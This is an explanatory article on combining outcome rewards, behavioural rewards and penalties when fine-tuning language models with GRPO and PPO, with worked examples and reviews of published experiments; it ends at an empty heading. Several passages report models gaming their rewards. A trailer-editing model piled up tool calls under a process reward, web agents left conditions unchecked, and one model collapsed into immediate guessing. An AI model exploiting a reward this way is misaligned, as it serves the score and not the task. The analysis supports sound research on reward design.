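# Composite multi-turn rewards: combining outcome rewards, behavioural rewards and penalties in reinforcement fine-tuning of language models

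## What is a composite multi-turn reward, and how does it change a model?

Reinforcement fine-tuning is further training for a language model that already works. The model produces attempts at a task, a reward function (a program that returns a number) scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that higher-scoring attempts become more likely. OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes repeating this loop, with several responses sampled per prompt. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, the older method, reinforcement fine-tuning doesn't need a worked answer for the model to copy, only a way to score attempts. It therefore suits tasks where nobody can write out the one correct sequence of steps but a program can check the result.

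A composite reward adds several scores into one number. A multi-turn reward applies to a whole exchange rather than a single reply. The two tend to go together because designers have several things to care about in an exchange with several steps.

Suppose a traveller asks an airline's assistant to move a flight to Friday, and the account holds two bookings, one to Chicago and one to Denver. The assistant can ask which flight the traveller means, or it can pick one and go ahead. Say it asks. The traveller answers Chicago, the assistant looks up the Friday flights, changes the booking and confirms. Each message or action by the assistant, with the reply that comes back from the traveller or the booking system, is a turn. The complete attempt, from request to confirmation, is a rollout. (In AWS's *Multi-turn reinforcement learning*, which has a similar support conversation as its running example,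 the attempt is an episode and the record of it a trajectory.)

In training, a script or a second model usually plays the traveller, and the trainer runs the same request several times. The model samples its words partly at random, so it may ask a question in one attempt and guess in another. These attempts, called rollouts, form a group. Groups are small when rollouts are long. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual size for agents as four to eight, because every rollout requires many passes through the model.

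### Three kinds of signal

An outcome reward scores the final result. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, write it as a function of the final answer and a reference answer, for instance one that checks whether the two match exactly. For the airline, the reward would be 1 if the Chicago booking ends up on a Friday flight and 0 otherwise.

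That number cannot distinguish good work from a lucky guess. An assistant that picks Chicago without asking, and happens to be right, scores the same 1 as one that asked. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ViRA*, describe the same problem in agents that answer questions about very large photographs by zooming in. Someone holding up a small device as if taking a picture is usually holding a smartphone, so "smartphone" tends to earn full marks whether or not the agent looked closely. Lin, Liu and colleagues made three versions of a street photo in which a woman holds a smartphone, a calculator or a TV remote. Two released agents, DeepEyes and ZoomEye, answered "smartphone" for all three.

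A composite reward therefore adds two other kinds of signal. A behavioural reward is a positive score for something the model did on the way to the outcome, such as asking a needed question or writing a valid tool call. A penalty is a deduction for a specific failure. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which studies a model that checks scientific claims using visual tools, describes one penalty for malformed or failed tool calls and another for length, which starts at a soft limit and grows linearly towards the hard limit.

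The usual way to combine the signals is a weighted sum,

$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

where each $r_k$ is one component, $w_k$ is its weight, and penalties enter with a minus sign. OpenAI's guide has a two-part case, half for a correct yes-or-no field and half for the quality of the explanation. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, use seven components to train models that write code: 0.05 each for correct format, valid syntax and successful compilation, 0.25 for running without an error, 0.60 for passing every test, 0.30 for structural similarity to a reference program and 0.20 for speed.

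### One formula, term by term

Chai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *PARL-MT*, train models to call functions over a long conversation, in settings such as airline and retail support. Every action in a rollout earns

$$r = \alpha_{\text{fmt}}[\text{template}] + \alpha_{\text{schema}}[\text{schema}] + \alpha_{\text{acc}}[\text{success}] - \lambda[\text{non-empty action}]$$

where a bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. The format term pays when the action has the required layout: a summary of progress so far, then reasoning, then the function call. The schema term pays when the call has a real function name and arguments of the right type. Both are behavioural rewards, since an action can satisfy them and still be useless. The success term is the outcome reward. It pays when a call satisfies the user's current request and leaves the system in the correct state. The last term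 is the penalty, a flat charge on every action that is not empty, and its purpose is to keep rollouts short.

The reward for the rollout is the sum of the rewards for its actions, with an optional discount for later ones. A well-formed action that does not complete the task adds $b = \alpha_{\text{fmt}} + \alpha_{\text{schema}} - \lambda$ before any discount. If $b$ is positive, each extra well-formed action raises the total, so a long failure can score higher than a short success. For example, if $b = 0.2$, success adds 1 and there is no discount, a rollout that succeeds in three well-formed actions scores 1.6, while one that fails after ten scores 2.0. The call penalty discourages padding only when $\lambda$ is larger than the sum of the two behavioural weights.

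Chai and colleagues state only that all four weights are positive and omit their values from the list of training settings, so the sign of $b$ in their runs is unknown. The trained model did not obviously pad. On 50 test dialogues, it averaged 23.3 steps and had an accuracy of 0.40, compared with 27.1 steps and 0.26 for direct inference without the method. But the method also includes a supervised warm-up and the running summaries, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect.

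### From a score to a changed model

A reward of 1.6 means nothing until the algorithm knows whether 1.6 is good for this request. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), answers by comparison within the group. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

with the mean and the standard deviation taken over the rollouts of the same group. The update multiplies the push on every token the model wrote in rollout $i$ by $A_i$, so a positive advantage raises the probability of those tokens in that context and a negative one lowers it. A clipping rule limits how much one update can gain from shifting any single token's probability, and a separate term in the loss holds the model near a reference copy of itself.

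Training does not directly adjust the probability of the traveller's words or the booking system's output. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the terms for the environment's responses vanish from the gradient of the expected reward, because those responses do not depend on the model's parameters once the model's action is fixed. This leaves the reward times the gradient of the log-probability of the model's own actions.

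GRPO is a simplification of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict how much reward will follow from each point in the text, and compares rollouts with that prediction. GRPO removes this network and uses the group's average reward instead.

For the airline request, the model generates four rollouts, each of which can earn one point for moving the right booking to the right day and one point for asking first.

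| Rollout | Outcome | Asked | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: asks, then moves the Chicago flight to Friday | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| B: guesses Chicago, moves it to Friday | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: asks, then moves the Chicago flight to Saturday | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D: guesses Denver | 0 | 0 | 0 | -1.41 |

The mean is 1, the deviations are 1, 0, 0 and -1, and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and -1.41. (Some implementations divide by $n-1$ when they compute the standard deviation. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) uses that convention, which would give 1.22 instead of 1.41.) With the outcome reward alone, the advantages would have been 1, 1, -1 and -1, and the lucky guess in B would have been encouraged as much as the careful work in A. Adding the behavioural reward gives B and C the same total, so B's lucky guess and C's failed attempt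 after a good question are neither encouraged nor discouraged.

### Only differences count

GRPO's advantages don't change when the same number is added to every reward in a group, or when every reward is multiplied by the same positive number. Adding 5 to every reward in the table gives 7, 6, 6 and 5, but the mean also rises by 5, so the deviations from the mean stay the same. Multiplying every reward by 10 instead gives 20, 10, 10 and 0. The deviations and the standard deviation both grow tenfold, so their ratio stays the same.

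Lin and colleagues wanted to strengthen the update on a photo when the model also answered the altered versions correctly, and did so with a multiplier shared by all the rollouts for that photo. Dividing by the group's own standard deviation would have cancelled the multiplier, so they divided by a single figure for the whole training batch. Most implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero, and the second invariance is exact only when that constant is zero. It also requires the term that holds the model near its reference copy to be outside the reward, as it is in *DeepSeekMath*. The standard PPO recipe puts this term inside the reward, where a tenfold increase in the task reward alone would leave the term with little influence.

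Only the ratio between the weights affects the advantages, so rescaling one component changes them. If the outcome in the table counts three points and the question still counts one, the totals are 4, 3, 1 and 0 and the advantages are 1.26, 0.63, -0.63 and -1.26. The lucky guess now has a positive advantage and the botched job a negative one. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove more generally in *MO-GRPO* that rescaling individual components can change which of two outputs GRPO prefers.

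Even the ratio is only half the story. Hu and colleagues write the advantage as a sum over components, which makes the other half visible:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k))}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Each component enters the advantage as its deviation from its group average. If all four rollouts in a group contain polite confirmations and politeness has a weight of 5, every politeness deviation is zero, and the term drops out of both the numerator and the denominator. Politeness then makes up most of the reward on the trainer's chart but contributes nothing to the update. Whatever its weight, a component affects the update only if it varies within the group. A component with the same value in every rollout of a group is a dead component in that group.

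A reward component's influence on the advantage can range from none to almost total. Ichihara and colleagues derive the correlation between a component and the advantage for large groups. When the components are uncorrelated with one another, this correlation equals the standard deviation of the weighted component divided by that of the total reward. For example, two uncorrelated components with weighted standard deviations of 1 and 5 correlate with the advantage at about 0.20 and 0.98.

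How often a pass-or-fail component varies within a group depends on how often the model passes. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of $N$ rollouts contains both successes and failures as $1 - (1-p)^N - p^N$, where $p$ is the success probability. Before training, Hu and colleagues' smallest code model passed all tests on 1.75% of the held-out programming problems, and 61.4% of its programs ran without an error. At these rates, if all problems were equally hard and groups had eight rollouts, the component for running (weight 0.25) would vary in 98% of groups, but the component for passing, which has the largest weight (0.60), would vary in only 13%. Problems differ in difficulty, which lowers both shares.

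A drawback of dividing by the standard deviation is that it magnifies tiny differences in reward. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* works through a group of eight rollouts in which seven rewards are equal and one is higher by the smallest possible step. The higher one gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get -0.35, exactly as if one rollout had succeeded and seven had failed. So when every rollout ties on the outcome, a bonus of a hundredth of a point for neat formatting can determine the whole update, and the update is as strong as if the rollouts had differed in outcome. Some variants of GRPO drop the division for reasons like this.

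A behavioural reward and a penalty can also have the same effect on training. Giving one point for asking always produces a score one point higher than deducting one point for not asking, so if the score applies once per rollout, GRPO produces the same update from either. The updates differ when the score applies once per action, as in Chai and colleagues' formula, because the extra point then adds up to different totals in rollouts of different lengths.

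### Why several turns make it harder

The outcome of a long exchange is known only at the end, and early in training it is usually a failure. If each necessary step succeeds 70% of the time, a three-step task succeeds about 34% of the time and a ten-step task under 3%. In groups of eight rollouts, all eight fail in about one group in thirty on the three-step task and four in five on the ten-step task. When every rollout in a group fails, the outcome reward provides no training signal, so the model learns nothing from that group unless the reward has other components.

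Trainers add behavioural rewards partly to provide a training signal where the outcome reward gives none. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) gives its driving agent a small reward for a wrong answer if the agent made at least one legal tool call. The stated reason is that a reward for correctness alone gives no gradient on the questions the model cannot yet answer, which are the ones the tools are for. Oddly, this means a wrong answer with a tool call scores higher than a right answer without one.

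In the airline example, suppose all four rollouts fail, but two ask first and earn the bonus. The total rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the advantages are 1, 1, -1 and -1. The update towards asking is as strong as if the two rollouts that asked had succeeded and the other two had failed, even though nothing in the group shows that asking helped. This may be reasonable early in training, when the designer knows that questions are useful and the model has not yet had a success to learn from.

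Long rollouts also make it harder to credit the right actions. GRPO in its basic form gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit, shows how much rollout lengths vary. A school-level maths problem takes one turn and 200 to 800 tokens, shopping and household simulations take 5 to 20 turns, and repairs to real software take 20 to 100 or more turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. One wrong tool call at turn 3 can make the whole rollout fail, and dozens of sensible actions after it then receive the same negative advantage.

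How much harm this does is less certain. Zhang estimates at one point in the survey that the signal for each action is roughly a hundred times noisier over 100 turns than over one, but later writes that no universal multiplier for length exists, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the actions vary together. The later statement is safer to rely on. Zhang also cites some direct evidence of harm from one set of experiments, in which agents with sparse end-of-task feedback settled into repetitive, safe behaviour.

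Rollouts A and C contain the same good question. Its tokens receive an advantage of 1.41 in A but zero in C, where the assistant makes a mistake with the date two turns later. The question's average advantage over many groups can still be positive, because the assistant succeeds more often after asking than after guessing. This averaging requires many rollouts, so some methods compute a separate advantage for each turn.

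## Do behavioural rewards and penalties improve on rewarding the result alone?

A trainer might reward an airline assistant for asking questions either to get more correct bookings or because travellers prefer an assistant that checks with them. The first aim is measured by accuracy, and the second by how often the assistant asks, provided accuracy doesn't fall. In experiments that change only the reward, results differ between these two measures. Adding behavioural rewards or penalties raises accuracy mainly on long tasks and on tasks where the model rarely succeeds. On short tasks that the model sometimes gets right, these additions seldom improve accuracy over the outcome reward alone, and a behavioural reward usually just makes the behaviour more frequent.

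### One search agent, five rewards

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMMSearchAgent*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, to answer questions about images, such as where a photographed awards ceremony took place. The model can answer immediately or first make up to nine calls to image and text search. They trained it with GRPO on 6,549 questions they built from news sites, using eight rollouts per question.

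The behaviour they wanted was searching only when necessary, so they needed a label for each question. Before training, the model attempted every question eight times without tools. If at least one attempt was right, the question got the label "tool-free". If all eight were wrong, it got "tool-required". About 34% of the questions came out tool-free. During training, the behavioural reward pays 1 if the rollout calls a tool on a tool-required question or answers directly on a tool-free one, and 0 otherwise. The total is

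$$R = 0.7\,r_{\text{outcome}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{behaviour}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{format}}$$

where a second model judges whether the final answer is right and the format term checks the layout and the tool calls.

The labels are rough. A model that gets a question right 10% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, so it usually gets some "tool-free" questions wrong. The team checked 200 questions labelled tool-required, by hand and with GPT-4o, and found that 78.5% needed outside knowledge.

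Four other designs used the same data and training framework:

- Outcome and format only, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.
- The same two components with a tool penalty, which multiplies the outcome reward by 0.9 if the rollout called any tool. Yan and colleagues copied this from an earlier search agent, MMSearch-R1.
- The original 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but with the behavioural part paid for any tool call, needed or not.
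- The original components with more weight on behaviour: 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Each cell below gives accuracy and then the share of questions on which the model called a tool, both in per cent. The last column is a plain average over the five test sets.

| Reward | FVQA-test | InfoSeek | SimpleVQA | LiveVQA | MMSearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 34.2 / 84.4 | 28.3 / 86.1 | 35.8 / 80.5 | 10.7 / 71.4 | 21.1 / 86.2 | 26.0 / 81.7 |
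| Full reward | 62.4 / 88.1 | 55.3 / 90.3 | 58.6 / 74.7 | 32.5 / 94.0 | 55.2 / 96.7 | 52.8 / 88.8 |
| Outcome and format only | 61.6 / 99.9 | 52.1 / 100 | 58.5 / 99.0 | 32.3 / 100 | 58.5 / 100 | 52.6 / 99.8 |
| Tool penalty | 56.9 / 83.4 | 49.7 / 83.2 | 54.7 / 63.4 | 29.1 / 88.4 | 48.2 / 91.2 | 47.7 / 81.9 |
| Bonus for any tool call | 58.8 / 99.8 | 50.3 / 100 | 56.7 / 98.0 | 31.2 / 100 | 46.8 / 100 | 48.8 / 99.6 |
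| Heavier behavioural weight | 57.6 / 88.2 | 51.3 / 94.8 | 55.1 / 71.4 | 30.3 / 95.0 | 53.0 / 96.3 | 49.5 / 89.1 |

The full reward is about as accurate as outcome and format rewards alone, averaging 52.8 against 52.6. Its 0.8-point lead on FVQA-test is barely larger than a discrepancy within the paper, whose main results list the full model at 63.1 on that test instead of 62.4. On MMSearch the simpler reward scores 3.3 points higher, but that test has only 171 questions, so the gap is about six answers. The best evidence for the behavioural reward is on InfoSeek, where the full reward leads by 3.2 points over 2,000 questions.

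The two models behave quite differently, though. With outcome and format rewards alone, searching carries no penalty and sometimes helps, and the trained model searches on practically every question. The model trained with the full reward answers a quarter of SimpleVQA questions without searching, but searches on nearly all of MMSearch. It is less clear whether it skips the right searches, because the tool-call rate doesn't measure whether a question needed one. Yan and colleagues put live search at 50 cents per thousand calls, so skipping one call on 11% of questions saves only about five cents per thousand questions. The remaining reasons to prefer the full reward are to reduce delay or to make the model selective for its own sake.

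Adding the tool penalty gave worse results than rewarding outcome and format alone on all five tests, by 4.9 points on average, and left the model searching about as often as before training. Yan and colleagues call the penalty contradictory because it penalises searches that the question requires. But the conflict is mild, since a correct answer after a search still gets a reward of 0.91, while a wrong answer in the right format gets 0.1. The harm more likely comes from groups in which every rollout is correct, because only the penalty varies there and it determines the whole update. If six of eight correct rollouts searched, those six get an advantage of -0.58, as if they had failed, and the other two get 1.73.

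Rewarding any tool call led to the same constant searching as rewarding outcome and format alone, with accuracy 3.8 points lower. A loss that large is surprising, because once every rollout in a group calls a tool, the bonus is the same for all of them and no longer affects training. Only outcome and format then matter, weighted 7 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. The untrained model already called tools on most questions, so the bonus should have stopped having an effect early. It may have done lasting damage before then, or much of the gap may be ordinary variation between training runs. The table gives one result per design, with no repeated runs, which is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

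The heavier behavioural weight raises the same doubt. Under the original weights, searching on a tool-free question increases expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.2/0.7, or 29 percentage points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.3, the threshold is 50 points. A model that would be right 10% of the time without tools and 55% with them then gets a higher expected reward by not searching (0.36 against 0.33). As these thresholds would suggest, the heavier weight reduced accuracy on every test, including a fall from 62.4 to 57.6 on FVQA-test. The model was also less accurate on all five tests than the one trained without any behavioural reward.

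Accuracy fell when a tenth of the weight was moved, although Yan and colleagues describe it as stable under moderate changes in the weights. Only the tool-call rate was stable, averaging about 89% under both weightings, so less frequent searching cannot explain the drop. Either the method is sensitive to this change, or single runs differ by several points, in which case most of the other gaps in the table are uncertain too.

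### Better behaviour at the same accuracy

A study in medical genetics separates the two measures more cleanly. In *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning*, Lee, Yates and colleagues (2026) trained a supervisor model to grade how strongly the published evidence links a gene to a disease. The supervisor sends articles to six specialist sub-agents, one for each type of experimental evidence, and then chooses one of five grades. The outcome reward depends on how close that grade is to the experts' grade. The behavioural reward compares the supervisor's calls to sub-agents with the calls implied by the experts' records. The two rewards carry equal weight.

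The four-billion-parameter version of the model reached 73.2% accuracy with or without the behavioural reward, but adding the reward raised the share of cases in which the supervisor made exactly the right set of calls from 8.2% to 45.5%. This share was 10.5% before training, so training on the outcome alone slightly lowered it while nearly quadrupling accuracy. Across three model sizes and two system designs, adding the behavioural reward changed accuracy by between -3.6 and +3.1 points, averaging +0.3, on a test set of 220 cases.

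A supervisor that picks the right calls in one case out of twelve but still gets three grades out of four right is evidently not relying much on the full evidence. Clinical curators need the correct calls as well as the correct grade, because they have to record which evidence supports the grade and revisit it when new studies appear.

*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result in open-ended web research. It compares agents before reinforcement learning, after outcome-only GRPO, and after training on a mixed reward that also credits cited evidence. After outcome-only training, the agents cited fewer web pages and met fewer of the question's checkable conditions than before reinforcement learning. They tended to work from the last few links of a question and leave the other conditions unchecked. The mixed reward raised both measures, and outcome scores were also slightly higher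 over the same period of training.

### Short searches leave little to gain

In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared existing methods without proposing their own, whereas most papers on this subject introduce a method and report that it beats the outcome-only baseline. They reimplemented three published ways of crediting individual search steps in one code base, along with an outcome-only reward given for an exact match with the reference answer. They trained models with each method on the same 9,000 questions, in five combinations of model and tool-call format, with at most four searches per question.

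The outcome-only reward had the best average accuracy in three of the five combinations, by 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0 points. In the other two, it trailed the best step-level method by 3.0 and 1.7 points. Most of these margins are smaller than the 2 to 6 points of accuracy gained by training on a repaired copy of Wikipedia. The standard copy for such experiments lacked documents needed to answer 3,321 of the 9,000 questions.

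The fault also let lucky guesses into the training signal. The outcome-only model answered 1,697 of those 3,321 questions correctly at least once, even though the evidence was missing. In 866 groups, nearly 10% of the training set, some rollouts succeeded and others failed, so GRPO rewarded whatever searching happened to accompany a correct guess. The step-level methods had between 698 and 890 such groups.

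The step-level methods did change how the models searched. At every step, Zhao and colleagues gave the untrained model the trained model's search history, had it write the next query, and compared the documents that the two models' queries found. One method, which favours actions close to the end of a rollout, improved the model's queries, which found 49.6% of the supporting documents, against 40.0% for the untrained model's. It also made the model stop sooner. Another method rewards each turn for raising the model's estimated probability of the correct answer. The model trained this way searched almost twice as often, and 40% of what it retrieved repeated earlier results, compared with 4% for the outcome-only model. On a weaker base model, whose probability estimates were presumably poor, the same method scored 29.7%, while outcome-only training reached 45.5%.

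These agents made about two searches per question. With so few actions, the final result provides a good deal of information about each one, so a finer signal can add little.

### Longer tasks

The most dramatic result in favour of turn-level rewards comes from M-ASK, the search system in Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Monolithic Architectures*. One seven-billion-parameter model, trained with PPO, plays five roles in the search, with different instructions for each. One role drafts a plan and a first answer, one chooses the next query or stops, one extracts evidence from the results, one edits a running set of notes, and one writes the final answer.

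During training, the answering role writes a provisional answer after every turn. The score is F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, and the three roles that do the searching and note-taking share the change in that score,

$$r_t = F_1(a_t, y) - F_1(a_{t-1}, y)$$

where $a_t$ is the provisional answer after turn $t$ and $y$ is the reference. Added up over a rollout, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the final score minus the score of the first draft. The turn rewards therefore add no new goal. They measure the outcome early and often, so each turn gets credit for its own contribution, and nothing in them pays for good conduct as such.

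Chen and colleagues then removed these rewards and trained every role on the final F1 alone. On questions that need a single lookup, the average fell by 3.91 points from 58.61. On questions that need several linked lookups, it fell by 15.23 points from 43.70, or about a third.

This seems to conflict with the short-search comparison, where outcome-only training did well on some of the same question sets. The results may differ because of how many decisions share one reward. A single agent making two searches has few actions to credit, while M-ASK's final score has to be divided among five roles over several turns. Instability may also contribute. Chen and colleagues ran an outcome-only, single-agent baseline ten times, and in nine of those runs performance collapsed to almost zero by step 1,000. If the ablated M-ASK was also unstable, some of the 15 points would reflect a failed run rather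 than slower learning.

Other studies of long tasks also found gains, though smaller ones. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents that take about 20 turns per question and finds that 100 training steps with step-level supervision beat 200 steps of outcome-only GRPO, with about 5% more computing time. *RSPO* (2026) uses learned turn rewards to guide exploration and the outcome reward to set the final objective. Its success rates were 5.7% higher than GRPO's on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played out in text, and 5.5% higher on WebShop, a simulated online shop. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), where agents write research reports, removing the process signal from the research turns lowered scores by 3.5 points on average and removing the outcome signal from them lowered scores by 2.3, so both signals helped. All three papers test their own methods, so their results call for some caution,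 given how the step-level methods fared under independent comparison.

A behavioural reward can also do more damage in longer episodes. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. A second model scored every turn, and this process score had half the outcome's weight in the advantage throughout training. The overall result was 0.334, compared with 0.413 when training used the outcome alone.

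The model had learned to keep gathering evidence. It made 166 tool calls per rollout instead of 52, and 44.1% of its rollouts hit a budget limit before finishing, compared with 0.3% under the outcome-only reward. On the task of choosing shots for a trailer, it scored 0.482, worse than the untrained model's 0.657 and about the same as the 0.478 for selecting every available shot.

Only the longest task improved, which involved adding sound and transitions to a rough cut and took more than 60 turns. Its score rose from 0.201 to 0.239, and to 0.293 when Zhao and colleagues phased out the process reward partway through training. They attribute the improvement to the mix of good and bad turns in long rollouts, which all receive the same advantage when only the outcome is rewarded. In the untrained model's attempts at this task, 17% of turns were labelled helpful and 36% harmful, compared with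 9% to 12% harmful on the three shorter tasks. This evidence is only suggestive, because the same model labelled the turns and supplied the process reward.

### When success is rare

Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on SWE-Gym, a collection of repair tasks from real software. Before training, the model succeeded about 4% of the time. At that rate, if all tasks were equally hard, about 72% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, and the model would learn nothing from those groups with a pass-or-fail reward.

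GRPO with a reward for passing the full set of tests reached 4.2%, almost no improvement. Rewarding the share of tests passed instead raised this to 22%. This is again a finer outcome reward, not a behavioural one. It works because two failed repairs can now receive different rewards if one passes more tests than the other.

The size of the gain should be discounted somewhat because the experiment used 90 training tasks and 25 test tasks. The SWE-Gym results are also described in the set-up as shares of tests passed, but labelled in the table as success rates. If the description is right, only one of the two models was trained directly on the measure used to compare them.

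A finer reward also has to be accurate. Wang and Ammanabrolu had other models write the tests, which gives partial credit without a trusted test suite. Rewards from CodeRM-8B, a small model specialised in writing tests, led to 7.2%, and rewards from GPT-4.1 led to 9.3%.

Behavioural scores can also provide a training signal where no partial outcome exists. *ARBOR* (2026) scored the search process against a shared list of criteria, which gave a usable signal to as many as 42% of the groups whose rollouts all had the same outcome. Accuracy on questions with several linked lookups rose by up to 4.2 points.

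How much a denser reward helps also depends on the training algorithm. Wang and Ammanabrolu tested this in TextWorld, a text adventure in which the agent moves between rooms and handles objects. They compared a reward for completion only, which came every 10.22 steps on average, with rewards for intermediate progress every 2.89 or 1.17 steps. They trained with PPO and with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others in its group. Each run lasted 3,000 episodes and started from a seven-billion-parameter model that succeeded 29% of the time before training.

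| Steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 (completion only) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.89 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.17 | 58% | 55% |

Under RLOO, each of the two dense rewards added 20 points to the completion-only result. Under PPO, the densest reward added 17, but the intermediate one eliminated the entire gain from training, leaving the result at 29%. Wang and Ammanabrolu attribute the difference to RLOO's unbiased gradient estimate, which they think makes it less sensitive to reward density. But they report only one figure for each combination of algorithm and reward, so a single bad PPO run would explain the 29% equally well.

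These experiments did not include dense turn rewards under GRPO, and the PPO results are a poor basis for predicting how GRPO would perform. On another TextWorld task with a smaller model, PPO raised success from 15% to 88%, RLOO to 51% and GRPO only to 18%, a wider spread than any change in reward density produced. Consistent with this, *RLVP* (2026) concludes from its own experiments that the benefit of a dense reward depends on the optimiser and on whether the model can reach what is being rewarded.

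## How can one part of the reward hide or starve another?

A component can have the largest weight in a reward and still teach the model nothing. Masood, Biso and Mombaerts (2026) describe such a case in *Custom reward functions for multi-turn reinforcement learning with Amazon Nova Forge*. They trained Nova Lite 2.0, an Amazon language model, to ask about unclear programming requests before writing code, and by the end of training it almost always did. The measured quality of its code barely changed, because the program that graded the code gave every attempt the same score.

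### The ask-before-coding run

Masood and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on 500 programming tasks, using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. In each task the model reads a short request that leaves out details. A simulated user has the full specification and reveals a detail only in answer to a question. On each turn the model either asks a question or commits code. Committing ends the rollout, and hidden unit tests then check the code's behaviour on particular inputs. Guesses should mostly fail these tests, so the task itself gives the model a reason to ask.

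The reward has four components:

| Component | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.0 | Share of hidden tests passed |
| Asked before coding | 0.6 | 1 for a question on the first turn and code later; 0.6 for a later question and then code; otherwise 0 |
| Guessed immediately | 0.4 | -1 for code on the first turn |
| Loop | 0.2 | -0.5 if the last two turns are more than 80% similar |

Leaving loops aside, the totals are:

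| First turn | All tests pass | No test passes |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Code | 0.6 | -0.4 |

Asking a question on the first turn is worth one point, since it earns the 0.6 bonus and avoids the 0.4 deduction. Correctness also ranges over one point. GRPO responds only to differences in reward between rollouts, so the two count equally, even though correctness has the largest nominal weight. A rollout that guesses and passes every test ties with one that asks a question and then passes none, and scores lower than one that asks and passes a single test. The question doesn't have to be relevant, but the rollout must end with code, so the model can't collect the bonus by asking questions forever.

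### A collapse into guessing

An earlier version of this reward gave the bonus for asking questions only if the final code was correct, and it included an efficiency term that rewarded shorter conversations more. The model converged on guessing on the first turn. The failure was visible during training because the mean reward stopped changing and the advantages fell to zero.

Correctness was close to zero on these tasks, so rollouts almost never earned the bonus. In a typical group every rollout failed, and only the efficiency term varied. Suppose that term gave 0.2 for one turn, 0.1 for two and 0 for three. In a group with one immediate guess, two rollouts that ask once and one that asks twice, the rewards are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and -1.41. The failed guess has as large an advantage as the one fully successful rollout in the airline example. Masood and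 colleagues don't give the term's weight, but the weight hardly affects the advantages when nothing else in the group varies.

Once every rollout guesses, the rewards in a group are equal and training stops. The model cannot easily leave this state. If one rollout asks a question and its code still fails, it earns less than the guesses in its group because its conversation is longer, and the update makes asking rarer again.

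The replacement reward gives credit for asking regardless of the result, penalises guessing and drops the efficiency term. All three changes were introduced together, so the run doesn't show how much each one contributed. The diagnosis is also uncertain. Masood and colleagues attribute the near-zero correctness to hard tasks, but their grading program turned out to be broken, and they don't say when the fault began. If it was there from the start, no rollout could have earned the bonus, and the collapse is not evidence about gating on working tests.

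*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a similar collapse, with more controls, in agents given a dense extra reward for accurate predictions. A 1.7-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 17.9% of 140 tasks without this reward and on none with it. A larger model reached between 40.7% and 48.6% in three runs without the reward, and 0.7% in a run with it. Filtering out groups in which every rollout had failed brought success back to 40.7%. This suggests that the damage came from those groups, where only the prediction reward distinguished one rollout from another. Most variants were run only once, and runs of the same design that did not collapse differed by as much as 17 points, but the fall from above 40% to below 1% is much larger than that.

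### Correctness stuck at one value

Under the replacement reward, Nova Lite's rate of asking rose from about 34% to 96%, and the usual training curves looked healthy. But the correctness scorer returned the same value on every rollout because it never properly ran the model's programs. According to Masood and colleagues, this typically happens when a test looks for a function under a different name, an import fails, or a setup error makes every test fail before it has checked anything. Each of these failures scores 0, the same as wrong code, so a broken scorer is easy to mistake for a hard set of tasks.

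An example with four rollouts shows why the fault was not visible in the curves. Two rollouts ask a question and two guess. If the broken scorer always gives 0 for correctness, the rewards are 0.6, 0.6, -0.4 and -0.4. Their mean is 0.1 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are 1, 1, -1 and -1. If the scorer works, and both rollouts that asked pass every test while both guesses fail, the rewards are 1.6, 1.6, -0.4 and -0.4. The mean is then 0.6 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are again 1, 1, -1 and -1, and the model gets the same update as when the tests never run.

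The mean reward would have climbed as well. If correctness is always 0 and every rollout either asks first and later commits code or guesses at once, the mean reward equals the fraction of rollouts that ask first, minus 0.4. Increasing that fraction from 34% to 96% raises the mean reward from -0.06 to 0.56, even though no tests pass.

Masood and colleagues report no separate measure of code quality. Asking more questions may have made the programs much better or not improved them at all, and a scorer that returns a constant gives the same score either way.

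### Did the asking reward starve correctness?

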